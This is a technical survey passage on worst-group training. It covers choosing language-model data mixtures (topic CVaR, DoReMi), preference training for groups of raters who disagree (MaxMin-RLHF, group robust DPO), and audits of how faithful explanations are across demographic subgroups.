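A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is cross-entropy, with the token that actually came next as the correct class. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that always split its probability evenly among 30 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 30. For worst-group training, the groups can be sources of text, languages, or sets of people who prefer different answers, and the group DRO update works as before. But some text is harder to predict, so raw losses are a poor guide to which source needs more attention, and different groups of people can want opposite answers to the same question.

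### Choosing the mix of training text

Adding training text from one source can make a language model worse at predicting text from another. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Yelp reviews, and it had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added nine news sentences for every review sentence, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, even though the number of training reviews stayed the same.

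The proposed remedy, topic CVaR, automatically sorts the sentences into 10 topics, then trains mainly on the topics where the model does worst, which together make up about a fifth of the text. Training on the worst individual sentences instead raised perplexity above 80, because training then concentrated on garbled sentences.

Topic CVaR also compares topics by excess loss, which is how far the model's loss exceeds an estimate of the lowest attainable loss. Suppose the model's loss is 4.1 on news and 3.6 on reviews, and the lowest attainable losses are 4.0 and 3.0. Training based on raw loss would focus on news, but training based on excess loss would focus on reviews, where the excess is 0.6 compared with 0.1 on news. Oren and colleagues estimated the lowest attainable loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without this correction, training focused almost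 entirely on news.

Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews, the rare source, by 5.5 points compared with standard training on the same mixture. This reversed about half of the increase caused by adding news. The study reports no matching figure for news, so its results don't show whether the gap narrowed. Standard training remained better on common news sentences. The method also does not aim for equal losses. If it reduced both excess losses in the example to zero, the losses would still be 4.0 and 3.0, or perplexities of about 55 and 20.

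Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose the training data for a larger model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the standard way on the default mixture of sources, or domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over the whole run.
3. Discard the proxy and train the large model in the standard way on text sampled according to those average weights.

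The objective in the second step is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\alpha \in \Delta}\,\sum_{i} \alpha_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, and $L_i(\theta)$ and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ are the losses of the proxy and the reference model on it. The reference model only approximates the attainable loss. If it does badly on a domain because it saw too little of that text, the excess loss will understate how much a better mixture could help.

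Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 domains including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. The table shows the average loss per token of the large model, which had 8 billion parameters, when trained with domain weights from small models of different sizes. The gap is the difference in loss between the worst and best domains.

| Source of domain weights | Average over domains | Worst domain | Best domain | Gap |
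|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 0.13 |
| DoReMi, 70 million parameters | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| DoReMi, 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| DoReMi, 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 0.11 |
| DoReMi, 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 0.10 |

Every version of DoReMi improved performance on all 22 domains, but the gap changed little and grew in one version. The version with the smallest gap performed worse on every domain than the 280-million-parameter version, so choosing by the gap alone would have selected a worse model.

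Some domains improved even though DoReMi gave them less weight. The 280-million-parameter version raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of one collection of medical papers from 10.7% to 0.5%, but the loss on those papers still fell from 1.60 to 1.46. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, that nearly random text offers little to learn, and that training on text in between also helps with other domains. The groups in the image benchmarks compete more directly, because a cue that helps classify one group leads to errors on another. When the large language model was the same size as the proxy, only 18 of the 22 domains improved on average.

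The reference model was essential. In a test with a 280-million-parameter model, the loss on the worst domain was 2.39 with default weights and 2.19 with DoReMi. When the proxy used raw losses, it rose to 2.66, and every domain did worse than with the default weights. *ProMix (2026)*, which chooses training data for robots, similarly reports that removing the reference model lowered success in the worst domain by 14.3% and average success by 3.8%.

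Later work on text mixtures has focused more on average performance and efficiency. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports higher average accuracy on test tasks than earlier mixture methods. *TANDEM* (2026) reports its clearest advantage when training text is limited. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that noisy losses can make DoReMi's weights swing widely, so finding a stable mixture may require much of the training text. *GRAPE* (2025) keeps the worst-group objective but applies it to target tasks, including multilingual ones, and favors the tasks that are improving most slowly.

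*CTC-DRO* (2025) treats languages as groups and compares standard training, group DRO and its own variant in speech recognition. It reports the character error rate for the worst language and on average, so readers can calculate the gap between them. Standard training left large differences between languages. For both robust methods, the paper chose when to stop training based on results for the worst language, which may explain part of any gain.

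### Learning from people who disagree

Preference training adjusts a language model to give answers that people prefer. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from these choices, either directly or through a reward model that predicts them.

A single reward model averages over the raters. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the rest belong to a group that prefers A one time in ten. Raters then choose A 74% of the time, and the reward model learns to score A higher for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the resulting loss to a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In their tests, a reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from two groups predicted 66.8% of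 the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. With ten times as many raters from the first group, it predicted 71.6% of that group's choices but 42.0% of the other's, which is worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF instead trains a reward model for each group. It needs no group labels, because it repeatedly assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, then retrains the reward models. It then looks for the policy (the language model, viewed as a rule for choosing answers) that maximizes the lowest group's expected reward:

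$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_u\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$, and the last term keeps the policy $\pi$ close to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each training step improves the result for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, with movie reviews. The majority (80%) wanted positive text and the minority (20%) wanted short text. Training with one reward model produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. The two preferences do not conflict, so one policy could serve both groups.

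They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original, for the first and second groups in each of three datasets. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Dataset | One reward model, raters 10:1 | One reward model, raters 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
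|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1 / 45.1 (10.0) | 56.0 / 52.0 (4.0) | 57.5 / 60.0 (2.5) |
| P2 | 54.0 / 46.0 (8.0) | 53.7 / 54.0 (0.3) | 54.5 / 56.0 (1.5) |
| P3 | 56.0 / 45.0 (11.0) | 55.9 / 52.6 (3.2) | 57.8 / 55.6 (2.2) |

Compared with the 10:1 column, MaxMin-RLHF improved the worst group's result, narrowed the gap and left neither group worse off. But balancing the raters alone accounted for 7 to 8 points of the minority's total gain of 10 to 15. The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the separate reward models on an even split of raters. With 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of MaxMin-RLHF's remaining advantage could be due to chance.

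*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lets the groups' reward models share what they learn, which helps when a group has few raters. With a minority of 1%, its average minority score on movie reviews was 16.5% higher than that of MaxMin-RLHF. On math problems, the minority's win rate was 10 to 20 points higher. These results cover only the minority, so they do not show whether the gap narrowed.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, by contrast, uses no reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the raters' choices directly, and minimize the highest group's loss:

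$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains the choices of group $g$. They also add the name of the group to each prompt. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to group relative policy optimization, in which a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt.)

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most common one in each country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Compared with the same training without group weights, the robust version improved the worst country's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst countries. They show these results in charts without exact values, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

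Two countries had lower accuracy even before preference training, which the researchers attribute to the original model. If the group numbers follow the order in which they list the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most survey questions (712), so balancing by size would have reduced its weight. In simulations, balancing did almost as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when they were the same size but differed in difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage if the groups are equal in size and difficulty.

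Newer methods extend this approach, but there is limited evidence on whether they close gaps between groups. *TPO* (2026) adds further levels of robustness to DPO and presents smaller disparities between groups as a possible benefit. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) finds that the more common GRPO has a structural limitation when groups' rewards follow different distributions, and proposes a modified version.

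### Opposite preferences and conditioning on the group

Suppose answer A fully satisfies one group and answer B fully satisfies another, and neither group gets anything from the other's answer. A policy that gives A with probability $p$ scores $p$ for the first group and $1-p$ for the second. The scores add up to 1, so no policy can fully satisfy both. If the first group is larger, maximizing the average means always giving A. Max-min training would give each answer half the time, which closes the gap but leaves each group with half the score it could get from its own policy.

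A gap can also remain under max-min training. Suppose B scores 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, while A still scores 1 and 0. The max-min policy always gives B, because using A at all would lower the second group's score. Only levelling down could then close the 0.2 gap. In this example of concept shift between groups, the right answer to the same prompt depends on the group, but nothing in the prompt identifies the group.

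Deciding which group is worse off can be difficult. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the rewards for A and B. Adding 5 to every reward for one group would therefore leave the predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group the max-min objective treats as worst off. The choice of objective is also a value judgment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting people equally, weighting groups equally and maximizing the lowest group's welfare express different priorities.

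Conditioning on the group, for example by naming it in the prompt, can remove the conflict because the policy no longer has to give both groups the same answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy then has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, g) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, g)\, e^{r(x,g,y)/\beta},$$

where $y$ is an answer to prompt $x$ and $r(x,g,y)$ is its reward for group $g$. No group weights appear in the formula, so the same policy is best for the average and for the worst group. This assumes a policy flexible enough to treat each group's prompts separately. Real models share parameters and have limited data, so group weights can still matter, as they did for Gemma-2B. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a related result for models that take the weights on several objectives as an input. If such a model comes within $\epsilon$ of the best result for every set of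 weights, it is also within $\epsilon$ of the minimax solution. Not every conflict requires this: *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) studies how to predict which pairs of objectives one model can satisfy jointly.

Conditioning can help every group and still widen the gaps. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, they used DPO to train a separate set of added parameters on the group's survey answers, with the same questions and number of examples for all groups within a category. They measured how often a model's preferred answer matched the group's most common one.

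Every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew in all five categories. The increase was statistically significant for political leaning, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, roughly doubling the gap. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. Equal amounts of data and a separate model for each group therefore do not guarantee equal results. The study did not use worst-group training, which might have given more weight to the groups that gained less.

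In the same study, on questions where groups' most common answers differed, training raised the match with a model's own group from 29.1% to 40.6% and lowered the match with other groups from 29.1% to 28.0%. Naming the group in the prompt, without training, raised the match with that group only to 30.2%. Conditioning on the group can therefore remove the need for a compromise in principle, but a model still has to learn what each group wants.

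It also leaves disagreements within a group unresolved. Zhao and colleagues scored only the most common answer, so a model could match a group perfectly on this measure while giving 49% of the group's members an answer they reject. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) derives a separate guarantee for each group, which can be much stronger when the group's members nearly agree on the best answer. Dividing people into smaller groups may produce such agreement, but it leaves fewer raters to learn each group's preferences from.

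## Audits of explanation quality across subgroups

Worst-group training can narrow a fidelity gap only if there is one to begin with. Before trying any remedy, Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four tabular datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Two sexes |
| LSAC | 20,427 | Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups |
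| MIMIC | 21,139 | Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes |
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | 6,150 | Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups |

For each dataset, the study trained two black-box models, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. It explained both with LIME, SHAP, a GAM and a shallow decision tree. Half of the data was used to train the black-box models, 30% to train the explanation models, 10% to choose settings and 10% for the final test. No model received the group attribute as an input. The study ran each experiment five times.

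### How large the gaps are

The table gives the mean fidelity gap between groups in percentage points, first in accuracy and then in AUROC. It leaves out SHAP, whose gaps were all zero when the explanations used every feature.

| Explanation model | Black box | Adult | LSAC | MIMIC | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Logistic regression | 2.4 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
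| LIME | Neural network | 20.6 / 3.0 | 12.2 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 0.7 |
| GAM | Logistic regression | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| GAM | Neural network | 2.4 / 0.5 | 7.3 / 5.2 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Tree | Logistic regression | 4.5 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 8.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 |
| Tree | Neural network | 3.4 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 1.0 |

Most of the gaps are small. In accuracy, 18 of the 24 are below 3 points. The six larger ones are all on Adult or LSAC, and five of them involve a neural network. LIME's linear models can imitate a logistic regression more closely than they can imitate a neural network.

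The paper's introduction reports gaps between subgroups of up to 7%, but its tables include gaps of 20.6 points in accuracy and 8.1 points in AUROC. Its other headline figure, 21%, is a maximum gap from average. This figure comes from LIME explanations of the neural network on LSAC, where accuracy was 21.4 points lower for one racial group than for all students.

The group with the worst explanations was often the largest one. For LIME and the neural network on Adult, the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below the other sex. The better-served sex therefore makes up about a third of the data (6.9/20.6), so the worse-served sex must be men. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and explanation model for the GAMs and trees, the largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven, the smallest group in six and a group of intermediate size in three. Oversampling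 the smallest group would therefore often favor people who already have better explanations.

The gaps are less certain than the published standard deviations suggest. On three of the four datasets, the logistic regressions' own results were identical across the five runs, so the runs probably shared one split of the data. If so, the standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of people. This matters most for the 8.1-point gap on MIMIC, which has a published standard deviation of 0.8. Only about 85 test patients were predicted to die, and a standard formula for AUROC gives a standard error of about 5 points for a difference between two groups of that size. The 20.6-point gap on Adult is much more certain, because the test data include almost 4,900 people.

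Performance gaps and fidelity gaps did not always match in size. The logistic regression on LSAC had a mean accuracy gap of 16.4 points between racial groups, but LIME's explanations of it had a fidelity gap of only 1.5 points. On MIMIC, the logistic regression's AUROC differed by 3.6 points between the sexes, less than half the fidelity gap of the tree that explained it. Balagopalan and colleagues observe that fidelity gaps were largest for the least fair black boxes, those for Adult and LSAC. The recidivism data do not fit this pattern. The black boxes' average predictions there differed by about 22 points between racial groups, more than the 16 to 18 points between the sexes on Adult, yet no fidelity gap exceeded 2.4 points.

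### Shorter explanations

A SHAP explanation is guaranteed to match the black box only if it includes every feature's contribution. Suppose the base risk is 20% and the black box predicts 60% for both a man and a woman. His prediction comes from two features that add 30 and 10 points, while hers comes from four that add 15, 10, 10 and 5. An explanation limited to two features gives 60% for him and 45% for her. At a classification threshold of 50%, only her explanation contradicts the black box. If predictions for women more often depend on many small contributions, the limit creates a fidelity gap between women and men.

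Balagopalan and colleagues varied the number of features in their explanations of the neural networks for MIMIC and Adult. With LIME and SHAP, using fewer features generally produced larger gaps. Trees limited to few features could also have larger gaps, but the pattern was less regular for global models. Shortening an explanation doesn't always widen the gap, because an explanation too short to be faithful for any subgroup has no gap. The LIME results in the table above use all the features, so they probably understate the gaps in the shorter explanations that people usually read.

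### What fidelity gaps hide about a black box

An auditor without access to a black box may have to judge its fairness from an explanation model. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) propose that an explanation preserves group fairness if it scores about the same as the black box on a chosen fairness measure. In their example, a black box approves members of one group when a feature exceeds 6 and members of the other when it exceeds 5. LIME produced a single boundary close to 5 for both groups, because the group with that threshold made up 73% of the population. If the groups were equal in size, the boundary would be near 5.5 and wrong for both.

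For demographic parity, the size of such a distortion follows from the theorem by Balagopalan and colleagues that links it to the groups' mean residual errors. The proof takes one step. Write the explanation model's prediction for each person as $E(x_i) = B(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where $B(x_i)$ is the black box's prediction and $\epsilon_i$ is the residual error. Averaging within groups 1 and 0 and subtracting gives

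$$\left(\bar{E}_1 - \bar{E}_0\right) - \left(\bar{B}_1 - \bar{B}_0\right) = \bar{\epsilon}_1 - \bar{\epsilon}_0,$$

where a bar marks a group average.

In the example with two thresholds, suppose 30% of the smaller group have a value above 6 and another 20% between 5 and 6, while 50% of the larger group have a value above 5. The black box approves 30% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger, a gap of 20 points. An explanation model with a single threshold of 5 approves 50% of both, so the auditor sees no disparity. Its mean residual is +20 points for the smaller group and zero for the larger, and the difference between these residuals equals the disparity that the explanation hides.

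The theorem is arithmetic, so it holds for any two models, however poorly one imitates the other. But it concerns only the mean residual error, which is the signed average error, and gaps in that measure ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 points in the audit. For LIME and the neural network on Adult, the gap was 0.8 points, compared with 20.6 in accuracy. An auditor who compared average predicted probabilities would see almost the correct disparity between the sexes, even though the explanations gave the wrong class much more often for men. Similar results are possible for other fairness measures, but for equal opportunity the averages would include only people with a positive true outcome, and an auditor may not know who those people are.

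### A simulated admissions officer

To estimate the practical effect of a fidelity gap, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who tries to admit the applicants who will pass the bar exam. The officer sees the black box's prediction and an explanation of it, but not the applicant's sex. The simulation assumes these probabilities of a correct decision:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
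|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Black box is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with a model's help. Balagopalan and colleagues chose the other two figures themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation might lead the officer to doubt a correct prediction but might also help the officer spot a wrong one. They counted low-fidelity explanations as poor, kept average fidelity at 85%, and varied the maximum gap from that average between 0 and 15 points.

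Larger gaps in explanation fidelity led to larger differences between men and women in the accuracy of an admissions officer's decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that unequal fidelity could cause more than 200 wrong decisions about the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

As a rough check using the assumed probabilities, suppose the black box is right for 95% of applicants, about what it would achieve by predicting that everyone passes. The officer then decides correctly for 91.4% of a group with 100% fidelity and 90.7% of a group with 70% fidelity. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, the sex with 70% fidelity receives about 230 more wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions is the same as with 85% fidelity for both, so the gap shifts errors from one sex to the other without adding any.

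The effect is also small, since a 30-point difference in fidelity changes decision accuracy by less than 1 point. It reverses for groups where the black box is right less than about 52% of the time, because a good explanation then mostly makes wrong predictions more convincing. These results depend on probabilities from a different task and on two guesses, and Balagopalan and colleagues call for studies with real users.

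### Stability, consistency and sparsity

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared other aspects of explanation quality between the sexes in datasets on German credit applicants and school students, and between racial groups in COMPAS. It applied six explanation methods to a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE approximate the model near one input. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients measure how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each feature. The last column gives the number of statistically significant differences between groups.

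| Property | Measurement | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (logistic regression only) | Share of the explanation's top five features that are also the model's top five | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity (both models) | Change in the prediction after adding noise to all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation after adding noise to the input | 5 of 36 |
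| Consistency | Change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an importance above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

In all, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. Seven of the 11 differences in the second fidelity measure involved neural networks, which fits the larger gaps found for them in the earlier audit.

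The results for SHAP look very different from those of Balagopalan and colleagues. SHAP had significant differences in 8 of 27 comparisons, second only to integrated gradients with 9, while LIME had 3. The two audits define fidelity differently. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's prediction for everyone, but the prediction may not be most sensitive to the five features with the largest contributions. A group can therefore have perfect fidelity by one definition and below-average fidelity by the other.

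A difference in sparsity is not necessarily unfair because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a model may use more features for one group than for another. Longer explanations for that group are then accurate, though they take more effort to read. Forcing all explanations to the same length could lower the fidelity of that group's explanations, as in the example with two and four features.

The audit gives better evidence of how common differences are than of how much they matter, because a p-value doesn't show the size of a difference or which group is worse off. The one significant difference in consistency, for LIME on the credit data, was between two groups whose explanations hardly changed from run to run. The five trials behind each test also used the same dataset, so they were not fully independent.

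Some audits instead measure plausibility, which is how well a model's explanations match the reasons people give. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that plausibility differs substantially between demographic groups for two standard text models, BERT and RoBERTa. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful if the model reached its prediction in a different way than the explanation indicates.

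### Explanations in words

Even an exact SHAP explanation can lose fidelity when a language model turns it into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain SHAP results for 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each of four datasets. One dataset covers employees in Saudi Arabia, and the hypothetical decision was to deny a promotion to those who seemed likely to leave. GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt the employee for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

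The cause was one to five years of work experience, a feature shared by about 53% of the women and 26% of the men. The predictive model treated this much experience as favorable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavorable in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it expected longer experience to be better. The same error produced a gap between younger and older employees, which remained when Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the ages they gave the language model. A language model can thus explain decisions less faithfully for one group even when it treats everyone with the same features alike.

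The two most expensive models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had no significant differences in faithfulness between groups. They made few faithfulness errors, so there was little room for a gap.

### Similar image explanations despite unequal predictions

In medical imaging, explanations are often heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced a prediction. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) found that these maps can be similar across groups even when accuracy differs. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, using a dataset of 90,595 retinal photographs. The network detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. The share of healthy eyes it correctly cleared varied much less, from 94% to 97% across five ethnic groups.

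To compare the explanations, Djoumessi and Berens followed these steps:

1. Create a heat map for each correctly classified test image and scale its values to add up to 1.
2. Average the maps within each ethnic group.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of average maps, which is zero if they are identical.
4. Subtract the divergence from 1 to get a consistency score, then average each group's scores with the other four.

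The scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.92 with one method of making heat maps and from 0.85 to 0.88 with another. Differences in disease severity did not explain the high scores. Among patients with the mildest stage of disease, scores with the first method were still between 0.79 and 0.87.

This is evidence that a performance gap need not come with visibly different explanations, but it does not show that fidelity was equal. Consistency here means that the explanations are similar between groups, not that they match what the network does. A method that always highlighted the center of the retina would get a perfect consistency score, whatever the network relied on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier tests in which some heat-map methods barely responded to changes in a model's parameters, so this is a practical concern. Conversely, if the network uses different parts of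 the image for each group, faithful maps should differ between groups.

The comparison also covers only correct predictions, so it excludes the misclassified images behind the performance gap, including 46% of the diseased eyes of Caucasian patients and 23% of those of patients of Indian origin. Averaging can hide further differences, since individual maps from the first method had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average, much lower than the similarity between the group averages. Djoumessi and Berens found no significant correlation between a group's consistency score and the network's performance on that group, but five groups are too few to rule one out.

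Comparing heat maps with the location of disease gives a stricter test. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used 1,345 mammograms on which radiologists had outlined cancers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumors do, so it can hide them. With Grad-CAM, a common method, the map's highest point fell on or within 5 millimeters of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others.

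About half of this 14-point gap reflected differences between the cases. Cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well than solid lumps. When Jaheen adjusted for the type and size of the cancer and other features of the images, the gap fell to 7.6 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

A heat map that misses the cancer can still be faithful if the classifier relied on other parts of the image. When Jaheen replaced the cancer in each image with a pattern filled in from the surrounding tissue, the classifiers' scores changed less for dense breasts, so they had relied less on the cancer in those images. Jaheen tested fidelity more directly by comparing the effect of removing the most and the least highlighted pixels. On that measure, no method had a significant gap between dense and other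 breasts after the same adjustment.

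## Experiments with robust and balanced training of explanation models

After their audit, Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the fidelity gaps in three ways. They fitted LIME's local models with JTT, balanced the groups in the data used to fit explanatory trees, and balanced the groups in the black box's own training data. JTT gave the most promising results, but they also changed how they chose its settings, so the training may account for only part of those results.

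### JTT inside LIME

LIME fits each explanation to artificial copies of one person's data, and nobody knows what sex or race such a copy should have. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore chose JTT, which needs no group labels. Their version works as follows for each person:

1. Generate the copies, record the black box's predictions and fit LIME's linear model in the usual way.
2. Convert both models' outputs to classes at a threshold of 0.5, and put every copy on which they disagree into the error set.
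3. Multiply the weights of the copies in the error set by $\lambda$ and fit the linear model again.

Apart from LIME's usual penalty on complex explanations, the second fit minimizes

$$\sum_{j} w_j \, \lambda_j \, \big(B(z_j) - E(z_j)\big)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is a copy, $w_j$ is its usual LIME weight, which is larger for copies close to the person, and $\lambda_j$ is $\lambda$ for copies in the error set and 1 for the rest. The threshold makes the error set a rough guide to where the fit is poor. A copy to which the black box gives 51% and the linear model 49% gets extra weight. A copy with 95% and 55% does not, even though the error is 20 times as large.

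When the black boxes were neural networks, JTT reduced the AUROC fidelity gap on Adult, LSAC and MIMIC but not on the recidivism data. On the recidivism data, LIME already had an AUROC fidelity of 99.0% and a gap of only 0.7 points, so there was little to correct. When the black boxes were logistic regressions, most gaps were already small and JTT made less difference. Gaps of 1 to 2 points could remain after JTT, including on Adult, where the original gap was 3.0 points.

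Only the reduction on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the 0.1 level. If each of four independent tests has a 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 34%. However, a two-sided Wilcoxon test, the kind used here, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real effect on the other datasets. The comparison covers only AUROC, so it does not show whether JTT reduced LIME's largest gap, the 20.6-point difference in accuracy between the sexes on Adult.

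In an ordinary classifier, JTT shifts weight towards groups that the first model often misclassifies. In LIME, each linear model explains the prediction for one person, so there are no groups of people to reweight. JTT can narrow a fidelity gap only if refitting happens to improve explanations more for the worse-served group than for others. Improving one person's explanation does not have to make anyone else's worse, because the explanations share no parameters.

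Refitting with JTT may not improve the explanation even for the person being explained. JTT gives extra weight to copies on which the explanation model imitates the black box badly, but Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity only at the person's own data. Suppose a black box predicts 20% for a person and 60% for two equally weighted copies on opposite sides of that person. If the person has the same weight as each copy, the best-fitting line is flat at 47%, which gives the right class for the person but the wrong class for both copies. Doubling the weight of the copies raises the line to 52%, which corrects their class but makes the person's wrong. JTT would help if the badly imitated copies resembled the person more closely than the other copies did. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly attribute the remaining gaps to error-prone regions that did not generalize to the test data.

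### Worst-group selection for fidelity

For the JTT version of LIME and the balanced trees, Balagopalan and colleagues chose the hyperparameters that gave the worst-served group the highest fidelity. Among the baselines, standard LIME used its default settings, and other models used the settings with the best overall AUROC. The experiment therefore changed the training method and the selection rule at the same time.

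This makes it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from JTT. In the image benchmarks of Idrissi and colleagues, where the training method and the selection rule also changed together, the selection rule accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Nobody knows whether the split would be similar for explanations. One could test this by fitting LIME with and without JTT, choosing the settings for each once by average fidelity and once by worst-group fidelity, and comparing the four results after equally wide searches.

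Ordinary LIME settings can also change the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise that creates the copies from 0.001 to 20. Gaps persisted over much of this range but were small at both ends. With very large noise, nearly all the copies lie far from the person and have almost no weight, so the linear model matches the black box almost perfectly at the person's own data, and fidelity approaches 100% for everyone. Worst-group selection that included this setting could close the gap without JTT.

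Such a choice could defeat the purpose of the explanation, because a model fitted to little more than one point can reproduce the prediction there, but its coefficients may reveal little about how the black box responds to small changes in the person's data. Selecting by worst-group fidelity would still favor that model. A safer comparison would keep the sampling noise fixed or also measure fidelity on nearby points.

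Balagopalan and colleagues report that neither JTT nor balanced trees significantly changed overall fidelity. For a measure that averages over people, such as accuracy, a smaller gap with the same average means that the better-served group's score fell. For example, if men are two-thirds of the data and have the lower fidelity, cutting a 3-point gap to 1 point without changing the average raises men's fidelity by 0.7 points and lowers women's by 1.3. AUROC is not such an average, and the published results do not include each group's fidelity. They therefore show that the gaps narrowed, but not whether every group did at least as well as before.

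### Rebalanced trees

The people in a global explanation model's training data have known groups. Balagopalan and colleagues randomly repeated members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, then trained a shallow tree to imitate the black box. This did not consistently reduce gaps by a significant amount. On MIMIC, the result was more promising with a neural network, but the gap grew substantially with a logistic regression. The lack of a consistent benefit is more telling because the balanced trees had the advantage of worst-group selection.

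A shallow tree can make only a few splits, so extra weight on a group matters only if it changes which splits the tree uses. Suppose there are 900 men and 100 women, and the tree has room for one more split. One option would correct its predictions for 60 men, and the other for 12 women. Standard training would choose the first. After oversampling, each woman counts nine times, so the second option counts as 108 corrections and training chooses it instead. Compared with the first option, this makes fidelity 12 points higher for women and 6.7 points lower for men.

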